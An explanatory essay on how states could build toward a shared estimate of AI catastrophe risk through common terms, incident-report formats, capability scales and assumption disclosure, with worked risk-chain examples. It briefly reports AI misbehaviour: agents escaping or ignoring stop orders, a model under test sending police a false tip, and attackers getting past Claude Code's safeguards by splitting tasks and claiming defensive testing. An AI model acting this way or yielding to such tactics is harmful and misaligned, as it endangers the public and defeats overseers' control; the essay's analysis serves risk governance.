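# What states could agree on before a shared estimate of AI catastrophe risk

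## What a shared risk number is, and what states could agree on before it

A shared estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a probability, or a range of probabilities, that several states accept for a defined catastrophe over a defined period. No such estimate exists. Governments broadly agree on which disasters advanced AI could cause, such as a terrorist using an AI system to make a biological weapon or a highly autonomous system escaping its operators' control with no way to regain it, but they don't agree on how likely any of these is.

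Even without a common estimate, states could agree on what terms mean, how to write up incidents, how to grade what AI systems can do, and how to set out the assumptions behind each country's own figure. These steps are partial because none includes a shared probability, and people who work on AI governance disagree about whether they would bring a common estimate closer.

### What the number has to specify

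States could first agree on which event the number refers to. Researchers and officials often quote figures for "P(doom)", a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating it, and that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Two ministers who both say 5% may therefore have different events in mind. Some laws are more specific. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. A state estimating the risk of this event should report a far higher probability than a state estimating the risk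 of extinction, even if the two agree about everything else.

The estimate also needs to specify a period, and usually what governments and companies do during it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed "takeoff" of AI capabilities lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance drops to about 40%. These figures are illustrative judgements, not measurements, but they have the right form because each is tied to a period and a policy.

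States could also agree on which systems the estimate covers. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm from a model by a factor that depends on how its developer releases it. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. An estimate that covers only the models a state's own companies sell would leave out foreign open-weight models running on that state's computers.

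Finally, states could agree on the form of the estimate. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which fixes both the event and the unit (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser, accepting either a probability distribution or a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical" (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Two governments that both write "moderate" don't yet have a common estimate, because one may mean 1% a year and the other 0.01%.

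### Why governments do not have one

AI catastrophes have no record comparable to the millions of flights that airlines log. Ziosi and colleagues describe historical data on the rarest and most severe AI risks as sparse or absent. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts face an earlier problem because they cannot fill in the list of possible catastrophes to which they would attach probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Even a chosen method may not produce a number. When Anterola and colleagues applied theirs to biological weapons, they found the public evidence too thin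 to support one.

Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. AI developers know what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that much of this information never reaches policymakers. Governments also keep secrets, and *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), predicts that some tests of dangerous capabilities will stay classified. Two states could therefore apply the same formula and get different answers because one has evidence the other lacks.

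States also worry about different AI risks, though the differences are easy to overstate. South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). But in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category except privacy. They gathered the documents in April 2024, before the change of administration in Washington, so the American ones may be out of date. Still, states seem to disagree less about which risks to consider than about how much weight to give each.

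Conflicting interests are probably the harder obstacle. Bengio and colleagues describe a trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it. They say this trade-off gets worse if rivals don't seem to be adopting comparable measures. A government that accepts an estimate of a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe will have to explain why it is still building the technology, which gives it a reason to prefer a lower number. A government that wants its competitors to slow down has an incentive to support a higher one.

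States have come close to this subject once, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that 27 nations and the EU announced there that they intended to define thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France. China did not join that statement. A threshold is a limit, but if the limit is a probability, states need an estimate to tell whether a system has crossed it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that acceptable risk thresholds may vary across regions. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, reviewed shared evidence for that report but gave no joint probability.

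### The risk chain

When engineers lack data on a whole disaster, they break it into parts. The model for this is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts split a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the results. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the study but warn that its technique assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail, which they mostly can't do for general-purpose AI.

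Murray and colleagues carry the idea over to AI by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. If the definition of the catastrophe already fixes the size of the harm, the last term drops out. Splitting the middle term in two then gives a simple risk chain:

yearly rate = serious attempts per year × chance an attempt succeeds × chance defences fail

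An attempt "succeeds" when the people behind it obtain a working means of mass harm, such as a viable pathogen. Defences "fail" when nothing then prevents the catastrophe. The third factor has to be the chance that defences fail given that the attempt has succeeded, or the product will be wrong.

The result is a rate, the expected number of catastrophes per year. If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant average rate, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−rate). This probability is nearly equal to the rate when the rate is small, but falls well below it when the rate is large. A rate of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%, while a rate of 1 gives about 63%, not 100%.

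Now take two imaginary states that accept the chain and the definition of the catastrophe but put in different numbers.

| | Serious attempts per year | Chance an attempt succeeds | Chance defences fail | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 (about 1% a year) |
| State B | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 (about 0.01% a year) |

If nothing changes, State A puts the probability of a catastrophe over ten years at about 9.5%, and State B puts it at about 0.1%. They agree completely about defences, but their estimates differ a hundredfold because they differ tenfold on how many attempts to expect and tenfold on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Neither of these differences looks outrageous by itself.

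The chain suits deliberate misuse best. For loss of control, an "attempt" would have to be something like an AI system acting to escape oversight, and Murray and colleagues concede that there is no AI-free baseline to compare it with.

### The four partial steps

An agreement on terms defines expressions such as "serious attempt" or "loss of control". Suppose an AI agent keeps running for an hour after its operators order it to stop. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so they wouldn't count this case, but an official who uses the term loosely would. In the risk chain, definitions first affect the count of attempts, and changing them can move a disagreement to another step without shrinking it. Suppose nine of State A's ten attempts were plots that were only discussed and had no chance of success. If A adopts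 a narrower definition that excludes them, its count falls from 10 to 1, but its chance of success per attempt rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and its yearly rate is still 0.01. A and B now agree on the number of attempts but differ a hundredfold on the chance that an attempt succeeds.

States could agree on a common form for incident reports. If thieves tried to copy the weights of a leading model (the learned numbers that make it work), both governments would record the date, the model, how far the thieves got and what stopped them. The GCSP essay cites two rules that could supply some of this data, California's duty to report stolen weights and New York's 72-hour window for notification. The forms could be sent through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Ziosi and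 colleagues note that the voluntary incident databases don't currently work together. Comparable records would help most in estimating the number of attempts. They would also help test the estimated chance that defences fail, which A and B both put at 0.1 but may both have wrong.

States could agree on a common scale of AI capability, with a description of each level. One level might be a model that helps a skilled attacker with single steps of a network intrusion, and the next a model that carries out the whole intrusion alone. A model's level affects the chance that an attempt succeeds and, to a lesser extent, the number of attempts, since easier tools attract less skilled attackers. Turning a level into a probability takes a further judgment. Murray and colleagues ask experts to suppose that a given test task is the hardest a model can do, and then to judge how likely a criminal group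 with that model would be to succeed at, for example, writing a certain kind of malware. Two states could agree on a model's level and still estimate that probability differently, one at 0.01 and the other at 0.001.

An assumption-disclosure template is a standard form on which a state lists the definitions, inputs and judgements behind its risk estimate. State A would enter ten attempts a year and name its basis, perhaps intelligence reports; State B would enter one and do the same. Anyone comparing the two forms could see that the states disagree about the number of attempts, not about defences. Jackson and colleagues describe a method of AI risk assessment that already requires analysts to document their assumptions and uncertainty, so states would not have to design the form from scratch. Disclosure can show where states differ on any of the three factors, but it does not resolve those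 differences.

None of these steps would make the states agree on the product. If better records persuaded State B that ten attempts a year is right, its rate would rise to 10 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.001, still a tenth of State A's. The rest of the gap comes from the chance of success, which capability levels describe but don't measure. The two states could sign a common estimate of 0.01% to 1% a year, but that range would be of little use to anyone deciding whether the risk exceeds 0.1%.

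### Preparation, replacement, or neither

Some expect small agreements to prepare the way for a larger one. The GCSP essay argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. They start with narrow, practical measures and build on them, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likewise expects early structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. Both arguments are about institutions, and applying them to a shared probability is a further claim. It is a plausible one, because states that record the same events in the same way have fewer inputs left to argue about.

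The opposing worry is that states will settle for a partial step and become less likely to seek or reach a common estimate. Something similar has already happened inside companies. Conventional risk management judges a risk by both its likelihood and its severity, but Ziosi and colleagues report that leading AI developers currently use capability thresholds to decide what is acceptable. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds measure only the source of the risk. The work of Anterola and colleagues shows why settling is tempting. They tried to estimate harm from biological weapons and could not defend a figure. For AI systems that automate AI research, they gave up on estimating harm, tracked the speed of progress instead, and arrived at a usable threshold. Diplomats who already have a workable threshold may see little reason to return to the harder task of agreeing on a risk estimate.

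Others doubt that a common estimate is needed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* holds that governance "cannot solely rest on probabilistic risk assessment", which leaves probabilities some role, and that it has to act on incomplete information when the possible losses are so lopsided. Whether states can agree to act without a common estimate depends on what the measures cost. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and a safeguard would halve its yearly rate. By State A's numbers the safeguard is worth about $50 billion a year, and by State B's about $500 million. If it costs $100 million a year, both states should want it and don't need to reconcile their estimates. If it costs $10 billion, as a serious slowdown in AI development easily might, A should pay and B should refuse, and agreeing on terms, forms or levels won't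 change that unless it also changes the numbers they use.

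## Agreeing on terms

State A's and State B's risk estimates could differ partly because the two states define "catastrophe" differently. A might count any AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, while B counts only those that kill at least 100,000. Agreeing on terms can remove that part of the gap. It is also fairly easy, since governments can do it without sharing confidential information or slowing AI development.

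### How a terminology agreement is made

Negotiators first collect the definitions each side already uses in its laws, standards and official papers. They then compare the concepts behind the words, usually by applying each definition to difficult cases and checking whether the results match.

US and EU law define "AI" differently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the US statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The wording follows a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. In 2023 the OECD's members, including the United States, added "content" to the list of outputs. The revised definition also says that objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it no longer mentions humans defining them.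 The European Union put a close variant of the new definition into its AI Act, but Congress has kept the old one in the US statute.

The newer definition plainly covers image generators, because they produce content. The American definition covers them only if a picture counts as a prediction or a decision. An AI agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it also fits the newer definition easily, but it fits the American one only if the objectives it started with are enough to qualify it. Officials probably wouldn't exclude either system in practice, but these governments no longer share a definition, as they once did, because only one of the texts was revised.

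After the comparison, negotiators can finish in any of three ways:

- They can adopt one definition. This gives the cleanest result, but at least one side has to change its law or its habits.
- They can map the definitions onto each other. Each side keeps its own, and a table states which cases fall under both and which under only one, so that an analyst can convert figures.
- They can record the difference. Each side writes down what it means, and nobody has to concede anything.

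States can use the same term but disagree about what it covers, or agree on what they mean but use different terms for it. The United States and China did both in 2026.

### "SI incidents" and "AI incidents"

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a communication channel "for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". China's official list in English, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a channel "for AI incidents". The Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses *rengong zhineng shijian*, the ordinary Chinese for "AI incidents".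 The rest of the English text on AI matches almost word for word, though the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and Xinhua "in" November.

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice, and that the parties could talk further and seek consensus as the technology developed. The two accounts don't quite match on whether the governments had agreed on the term, but the channel still went ahead on paper.

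For now, the difference between "AI" and "SI" is almost entirely verbal. President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to say "SI", short for "super intelligence", which the order defines as whatever the existing statute calls AI. That includes spam filters. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for the time being.

That could change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" (SI) was already a technical term before Trump adopted it. AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu predicts Congress will reserve SI for frontier language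 models at or near that level. If officials came to use the term that way, Beijing would class an accident with older military targeting software as an AI incident, but Washington would not class it as an SI incident, and an American duty officer might see no reason to pick up the phone.

American usage is already split. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and the State Department uses both terms on a single web page about AI supply chains. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, and he presumably doesn't use that word for simpler AI such as spam filters.

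Diplomats worry less than they should about the word "incident", because both sides use it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. Neither did Xinhua. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. If an AI agent run by an American company got into a Chinese electricity network and shut down a substation, Washington might call it an incident and Beijing might call it an attack. A definition of "incident", such as the OECD's, might help with this, but replacing "SI" with "AI" would not.

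### "Strategic stability"

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. Arms-control specialists traditionally use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither nuclear power has an incentive to strike first.

Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares what each side published after the summit. She writes that in Washington the phrase often implies reducing risk between rival powers, and the White House presented it alongside aircraft orders, farm purchases and a new Board of Trade. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave it a much more political meaning, which included keeping competition within proper limits and respecting China's "core interests". He also tied it to the three joint communiqués on which the two countries base their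 relations. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the countries, but the White House fact sheet on the summit didn't mention it.

For example, an American arms sale to Taiwan would almost certainly damage strategic stability as Wang interprets the term, but might not affect it at all under the American interpretation.

By September the two texts had moved closer. In May the American text based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 深圳新闻网, described this as a step beyond May that provided a basis for a relationship with cooperation at its core, measured competition, manageable differences and the prospect of peace. Neither government's list of outcomes defined "respect", and there's no sign that the two meanings of stability have converged.

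Ambiguity like this can help a summit, as diplomats would rightly argue, but it is useless in a risk estimate. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because each leader could go home with the stability he wanted, and a demand for precision might have left them with no joint phrase. But if two governments each put the yearly chance of a "breakdown of strategic stability" at 5%, an analyst couldn't conclude that they agreed, since one might be thinking of nuclear war and the other of a visit to Taipei.

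### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translation causes a similar problem even when nobody wants ambiguity. Engineers writing in English mostly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who intend harm. Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both. Russian *bezopasnost* and German *Sicherheit* work in much the same way.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and a translator's choice between them affects what a document seems to be about. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a set of *anquan* requirements for generative AI services, which appear in English both as "safety requirements" and as "security requirements". The risks they list include discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. They also include content that violates "core socialist values", which few American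 officials would call a safety or security risk. Translating into Chinese can also lose a distinction. Britain signalled a change of priorities in 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but a Chinese text can use *anquan* for both names.

If the November dialogue produced a promise to cooperate on AI *anquan*, Chinese officials could take that to cover models that escape their operators' control, the theft of model weights, and banned political speech. American officials who read "AI safety" in the English version might expect to discuss only the first of these.

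The nuclear industry has dealt for decades with the problem of distinguishing safety from security in Chinese. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses *he anquan* for nuclear safety in its Chinese documents and *he anbao* for nuclear security, but Chinese officials still called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 *he anquan* summits. AI negotiators could promote a similar pair of words. It would probably work better to avoid the abstract noun and list the cases that a promise covers, since a phrase like "theft of model weights" translates quite well.

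### What terminology projects have produced

American and Chinese experts have worked on this vocabulary for years. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. According to Xiao and colleagues, it has held 14 rounds and produced three research reports on AI terminology. It is a "Track 2" dialogue, meaning that its participants, such as scholars and retired officers, cannot commit their governments. This allowed the experts to keep going through periods when officials weren't talking. The two governments held their first official AI meeting only in May 2024, and in May 2026 they had to agree to restart dialogue.

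The Tsinghua researchers say their exchanges deepened mutual understanding, but they do not claim official adoption. When the two governments announced the incident channel in September, they attached no definitions from the dialogue or elsewhere. The work may still be useful if officials ask for it. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants to extend this agreement to other strategic systems and suggests that Track 2 participants start by working out the definition and scope.

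The European Union and the United States published an officially backed list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and an expanded edition in April 2024, through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and senior officials. Experts on both sides took many of the definitions from existing standards and official documents. The list has no legal force, and the two governments, though friendly, still legislate from separate definitions. The EU's AI Act, which became law a few months after the second edition, contains its own, and US law still has the wording about human-defined objectives.

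ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a standard for AI concepts and terminology, has the widest membership of these projects. It was written by a joint committee of the two main international standards organisations. National standards bodies take part in the committee, including those of the United States and China. European standards organisations have adopted it as a European standard. China issued its own national standard on AI terminology in the same year. The international and Chinese standards are both voluntary, and their main users are engineers.

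The ISO standard does not define "catastrophe" or "loss of control", so it would not help states much in defining the event for a common estimate. It defines "risk" as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", wording taken from general risk management. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Because only the Act's definition includes probability, a company could fully satisfy the ISO definition with a written description of what might go wrong, but a regulator applying the Act's definition would be right to object if the company gave no number.

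### The nuclear powers' glossary

The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have produced an official glossary together, despite being rivals. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, its members called on the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to make progress on disarmament and to build confidence through greater transparency. Partly in response, the five set up a working group on nuclear terms, led by China. They presented the *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* at the next review conference, in 2015. It defines more than 200 terms and has versions in Chinese, English, French and Russian.

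The glossary suited China, which publishes less about its arsenal than the United States does, because China could define terms without revealing how many warheads it had. Most entries were technical or treaty terms, many of which the IAEA had already defined. The five mostly avoided disputed terms from nuclear doctrine, such as "strategic stability".

Disarmament campaigners and many states without nuclear weapons had waited five years for progress on the weapons themselves and saw a dictionary as a poor substitute. Defenders answered that the work had brought five nuclear bureaucracies into regular contact and given them a task they could finish together.

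The 2015 conference ended without an agreed final document, mainly because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, rather than because of the glossary. In 2019 the five agreed on a second phase of work on the glossary, again led by China. In January 2022 their leaders jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The five have never published a joint estimate of how likely a nuclear war is, but they never set out to produce one, so this is weak evidence on whether glossaries help or hinder common estimates.

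Rivals can complete a long glossary if they avoid the terms they disagree on. An AI glossary written that way would easily define "model weights" and "training run", but it might well leave out "incident" and "loss of control", which matter more for a shared risk estimate.

### How much of a disagreement can be verbal

Suppose the two imaginary states, which put the yearly rate of AI catastrophe at 0.01 and 0.0001, no longer share a definition of it. State A counts disasters that kill at least 1,000 people, and State B counts only those that kill at least 100,000. To compare their figures, an analyst has to ask A what share of the disasters that kill at least 1,000 people would kill at least 100,000. Multiplying A's rate by that share converts it to B's threshold.

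| A's answer | A's rate at 100,000 deaths | B's rate at 100,000 deaths | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A is 100 times higher |
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | A is 10 times higher |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | B is 10 times higher |

Depending on A's answer, then, the definitions could account for none of the hundredfold gap or for all of it. They could even hide a disagreement in the opposite direction, as in the last row, where B turns out to be the more worried of the two. In symbols, with A(1,000) for A's rate at 1,000 deaths and so on:

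A(1,000) ÷ B(100,000) = [A(1,000) ÷ A(100,000)] × [A(100,000) ÷ B(100,000)]

The first bracket is the verbal part and the second is the real disagreement at B's threshold.

The answer depends heavily on which kind of disaster A is worried about. A pathogen that spreads easily from person to person and has killed 1,000 people may well kill 100,000, so A's share would be high and little of the gap would come from the difference in definitions. A cyberattack on hospitals is much less likely to grow a hundredfold. If A is mostly worried about cyberattacks, most of its apparent alarm could come from its lower threshold.

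A and B may disagree about how many of these disasters would reach 100,000 deaths. Suppose A thinks 1 in 100 would, and B thinks 1 in 2 would. At 100,000 deaths, both put the rate at 0.0001. At 1,000 deaths, A's rate is 0.01 and B's is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so A's is fifty times B's. If they adopted B's definition, they would appear to share an estimate while still disagreeing greatly about disasters that kill a few thousand people.

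I would have each state report a rate at both thresholds instead of arguing over which one is correct. That gives four numbers instead of two, so anyone can see where the states disagree. They could add a third threshold for the laws in California and New York, which start at roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries. With this mapping option, neither state has to change its definition of catastrophe.

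### What shared terms cannot do

Once A and B use the same threshold, any remaining gap between their estimates comes from their judgements about attempts, success and defences. A definition provides no evidence about any of these.

Agreeing on definitions also doesn't establish what happened in a particular case. Suppose both states count deaths "caused by an AI system", and 2,000 people die in a heatwave after a blackout involving errors by both grid-control software and a human operator. Investigators would need the logs to determine whether the AI caused those deaths. If the power company is state-owned and won't release them, the other state will probably reach its own conclusion.

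Governments may also favor definitions that suit their interests. A government that wants to report a low risk has a reason to set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100,000 deaths rather than 1,000, and one that fears new obligations may resist any joint definition. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. An official who takes that view could accept a table showing how American and Chinese terms correspond, but would probably oppose a single binding definition of "AI catastrophe", because another government could later cite it as the point at which Washington has to act.

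## Agreeing on a format for incident reports

Two states that use the same terms can still keep records that can't be compared. If State A logs ten serious attempts a year and State B logs one, part of the gap may come from how their officials write up what they see. With a common form, each government could add the other's incidents to its own and check whether both had recorded the same event. The OECD probably has the most developed version. It published definitions in 2024 and a reporting form based on them in 2025.

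### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, sort events by whether they have already caused harm. They define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
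- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A serious incident involves a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a serious case of either of the other two harms. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

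The definition of an incident is broad enough that damage to a company's reputation or training a model on copyrighted text can qualify, so most incidents will have little to do with catastrophe. The definition of a disaster doesn't specify a number of deaths, so it covers both a chemical leak that overwhelms one town's hospitals and a pandemic that kills millions. A government that knew only that a disaster had occurred couldn't tell whether the deaths had passed State A's threshold of 1,000 or State B's of 100,000.

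Hazards matter especially for a risk estimate because there are no AI catastrophes to count. Perset and Aranda include both near misses and AI-related risks in general among hazards. A company that reports twelve hazards might therefore mean that twelve agents almost escaped their test environments, or that its engineers found twelve weak points in a design. An analyst counting attempts needs to tell these apart. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use "hazard" for a condition of the system and "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but didn't.

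### From 88 candidate fields to 29

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, assembled the form from four existing sources:

- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, which helps policymakers compare them
- the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms run by the Responsible AI Collaborative
- the OECD's portal on product recalls, with government notices about faulty goods from 47 jurisdictions
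- the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects press reports

The four sources gave 88 candidate fields. The OECD team kept ten because they appeared in at least three of the sources, then added 19 that it considered essential and the first ten did not cover. About two-thirds of the form therefore rests on the team's judgement rather than on common practice.

| Dimension | Candidate fields | Fields kept |
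|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (title, date, country and so on) | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 29 |

The largest cut was to technical detail, from 25 fields on training data and the model in the sources to four in the form. That makes sense for a form that anyone may submit, since the victim of a faulty benefits decision can't know what data the system learned from. It suits a risk analyst less well, because an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the model.

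### What the form requires and what it leaves out

Submitters have to fill in only seven of the 29 fields: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

Submitters choose the system's link to the incident from a list that includes direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. Another option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers both a doctor who trusts a bad diagnosis and a terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack. Submitters have space to explain, but counting ticked boxes would not give a meaningful estimate of the number of attempts at misuse.

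The optional fields include the system's name and version, its developer, the date, the country, any figures for the harm, and how autonomously the system acted. A valid report could leave all of these blank. If the United States and China each filed such a report, an analyst might be unable to tell whether both reports described the same event. In practice most people would mention the date and the system in their description, and a language model can now extract such details from free text quite reliably, but only if the submitter included them.

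None of the 29 fields measures exposure, the amount of AI use from which the incidents come. The closest is "breadth of deployment", which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. Ten escapes in a million agent runs would be far more worrying than ten in a billion, but both could come from systems with "widespread deployment". The OECD could not easily fix this by adding a field, because exposure describes a system over a period, not a single incident. Companies would have to report it separately before anyone could calculate incident rates.

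The form also has no field for the date of discovery. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police learned of it in early October. The form has one field for when an incident first occurred, so the two months before detection would go unrecorded unless someone described them. That delay is perhaps the most useful fact in the case for a risk estimate, because it shows how slowly a defence worked. The form does not have a field for which safeguard stopped an event, either. "Actions taken" covers the response, which may have come long after the danger had passed.

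### Why the OECD chose flexibility

Perset and colleagues wanted a form that would complement national reporting systems without replacing them. A long list of compulsory fields would have conflicted with some countries' laws on privacy, trade secrets and security. Optional fields also make reporting quicker and let people with partial knowledge contribute. The OECD sees some value in inconsistent reports, since the differences may show how each country perceives incidents.

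Timing was another reason to prefer a loose format. Perset and colleagues argued that countries should align their reporting before setting up their own systems, because doing it afterwards would be costly and inefficient. A loose format that governments could accept in 2025 therefore seemed better than a strict one they might accept in 2030.

This makes reports harder to compare, even in the mandatory fields, because each jurisdiction may decide for itself what makes an incident serious. If faulty grid software cuts power to a city for six hours, State A could record a serious incident and State B an ordinary one, and both would have filled in the form correctly. The optional fields have a worse problem, because companies are unlikely to leave them blank at random. A company has most reason to skip the question on autonomy when an honest answer would embarrass it.

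States can make the form stricter without reopening negotiations at the OECD, though. Any authority that uses it may make more fields mandatory, so two governments could agree to require the same extra fields. China belongs neither to the OECD nor to the Global Partnership on AI, which approved the form, but the form is public, so China could use it or copy parts of it.

### The form filled in for one case

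In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, for cyber-espionage. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but Beijing rejected the attribution. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number. They got past the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few key decisions.

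Here is how a submitter could fill in the main fields. Asterisks mark the mandatory ones.

| Field | Answer | Does it bear on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Title* | Espionage campaign carried out largely by an AI agent | No |
| Description* | The account above | Yes, since it holds details that have no field of their own |
| Link to the AI system* | Overreliance and intentional misuse | Yes, if the submitter specifies misuse |
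| Submitter* | The system's developer | Only as a guide to reliability |
| Supporting material* | Anthropic's public report | Only as a guide to reliability |
| Severity* | Incident, arguably serious incident | Slightly |
| Harm type* | Economic or property; public interest | Slightly |
| System and version | Claude Code, with the underlying model | Yes: it links the attack to a level of capability |
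| Developer | Anthropic | Slightly |
| Date | September 2025, when Anthropic detected the campaign | Yes: analysts need dates to count attempts per year |
| Countries | Several | Slightly: it helps to catch duplicate reports |
| Quantified harm | About 30 targets and a few break-ins; no public total for losses | Yes: it gives a rough success rate for this kind of attack |
| Critical functions | Financial services; government operations | Yes: it shows what attackers tried to reach |
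| Autonomy level | Medium | Yes: it shows how much skilled labour the AI replaced |
| Actions taken | Anthropic banned the accounts, warned victims and contacted authorities | Yes: it shows which defences worked, and how late |

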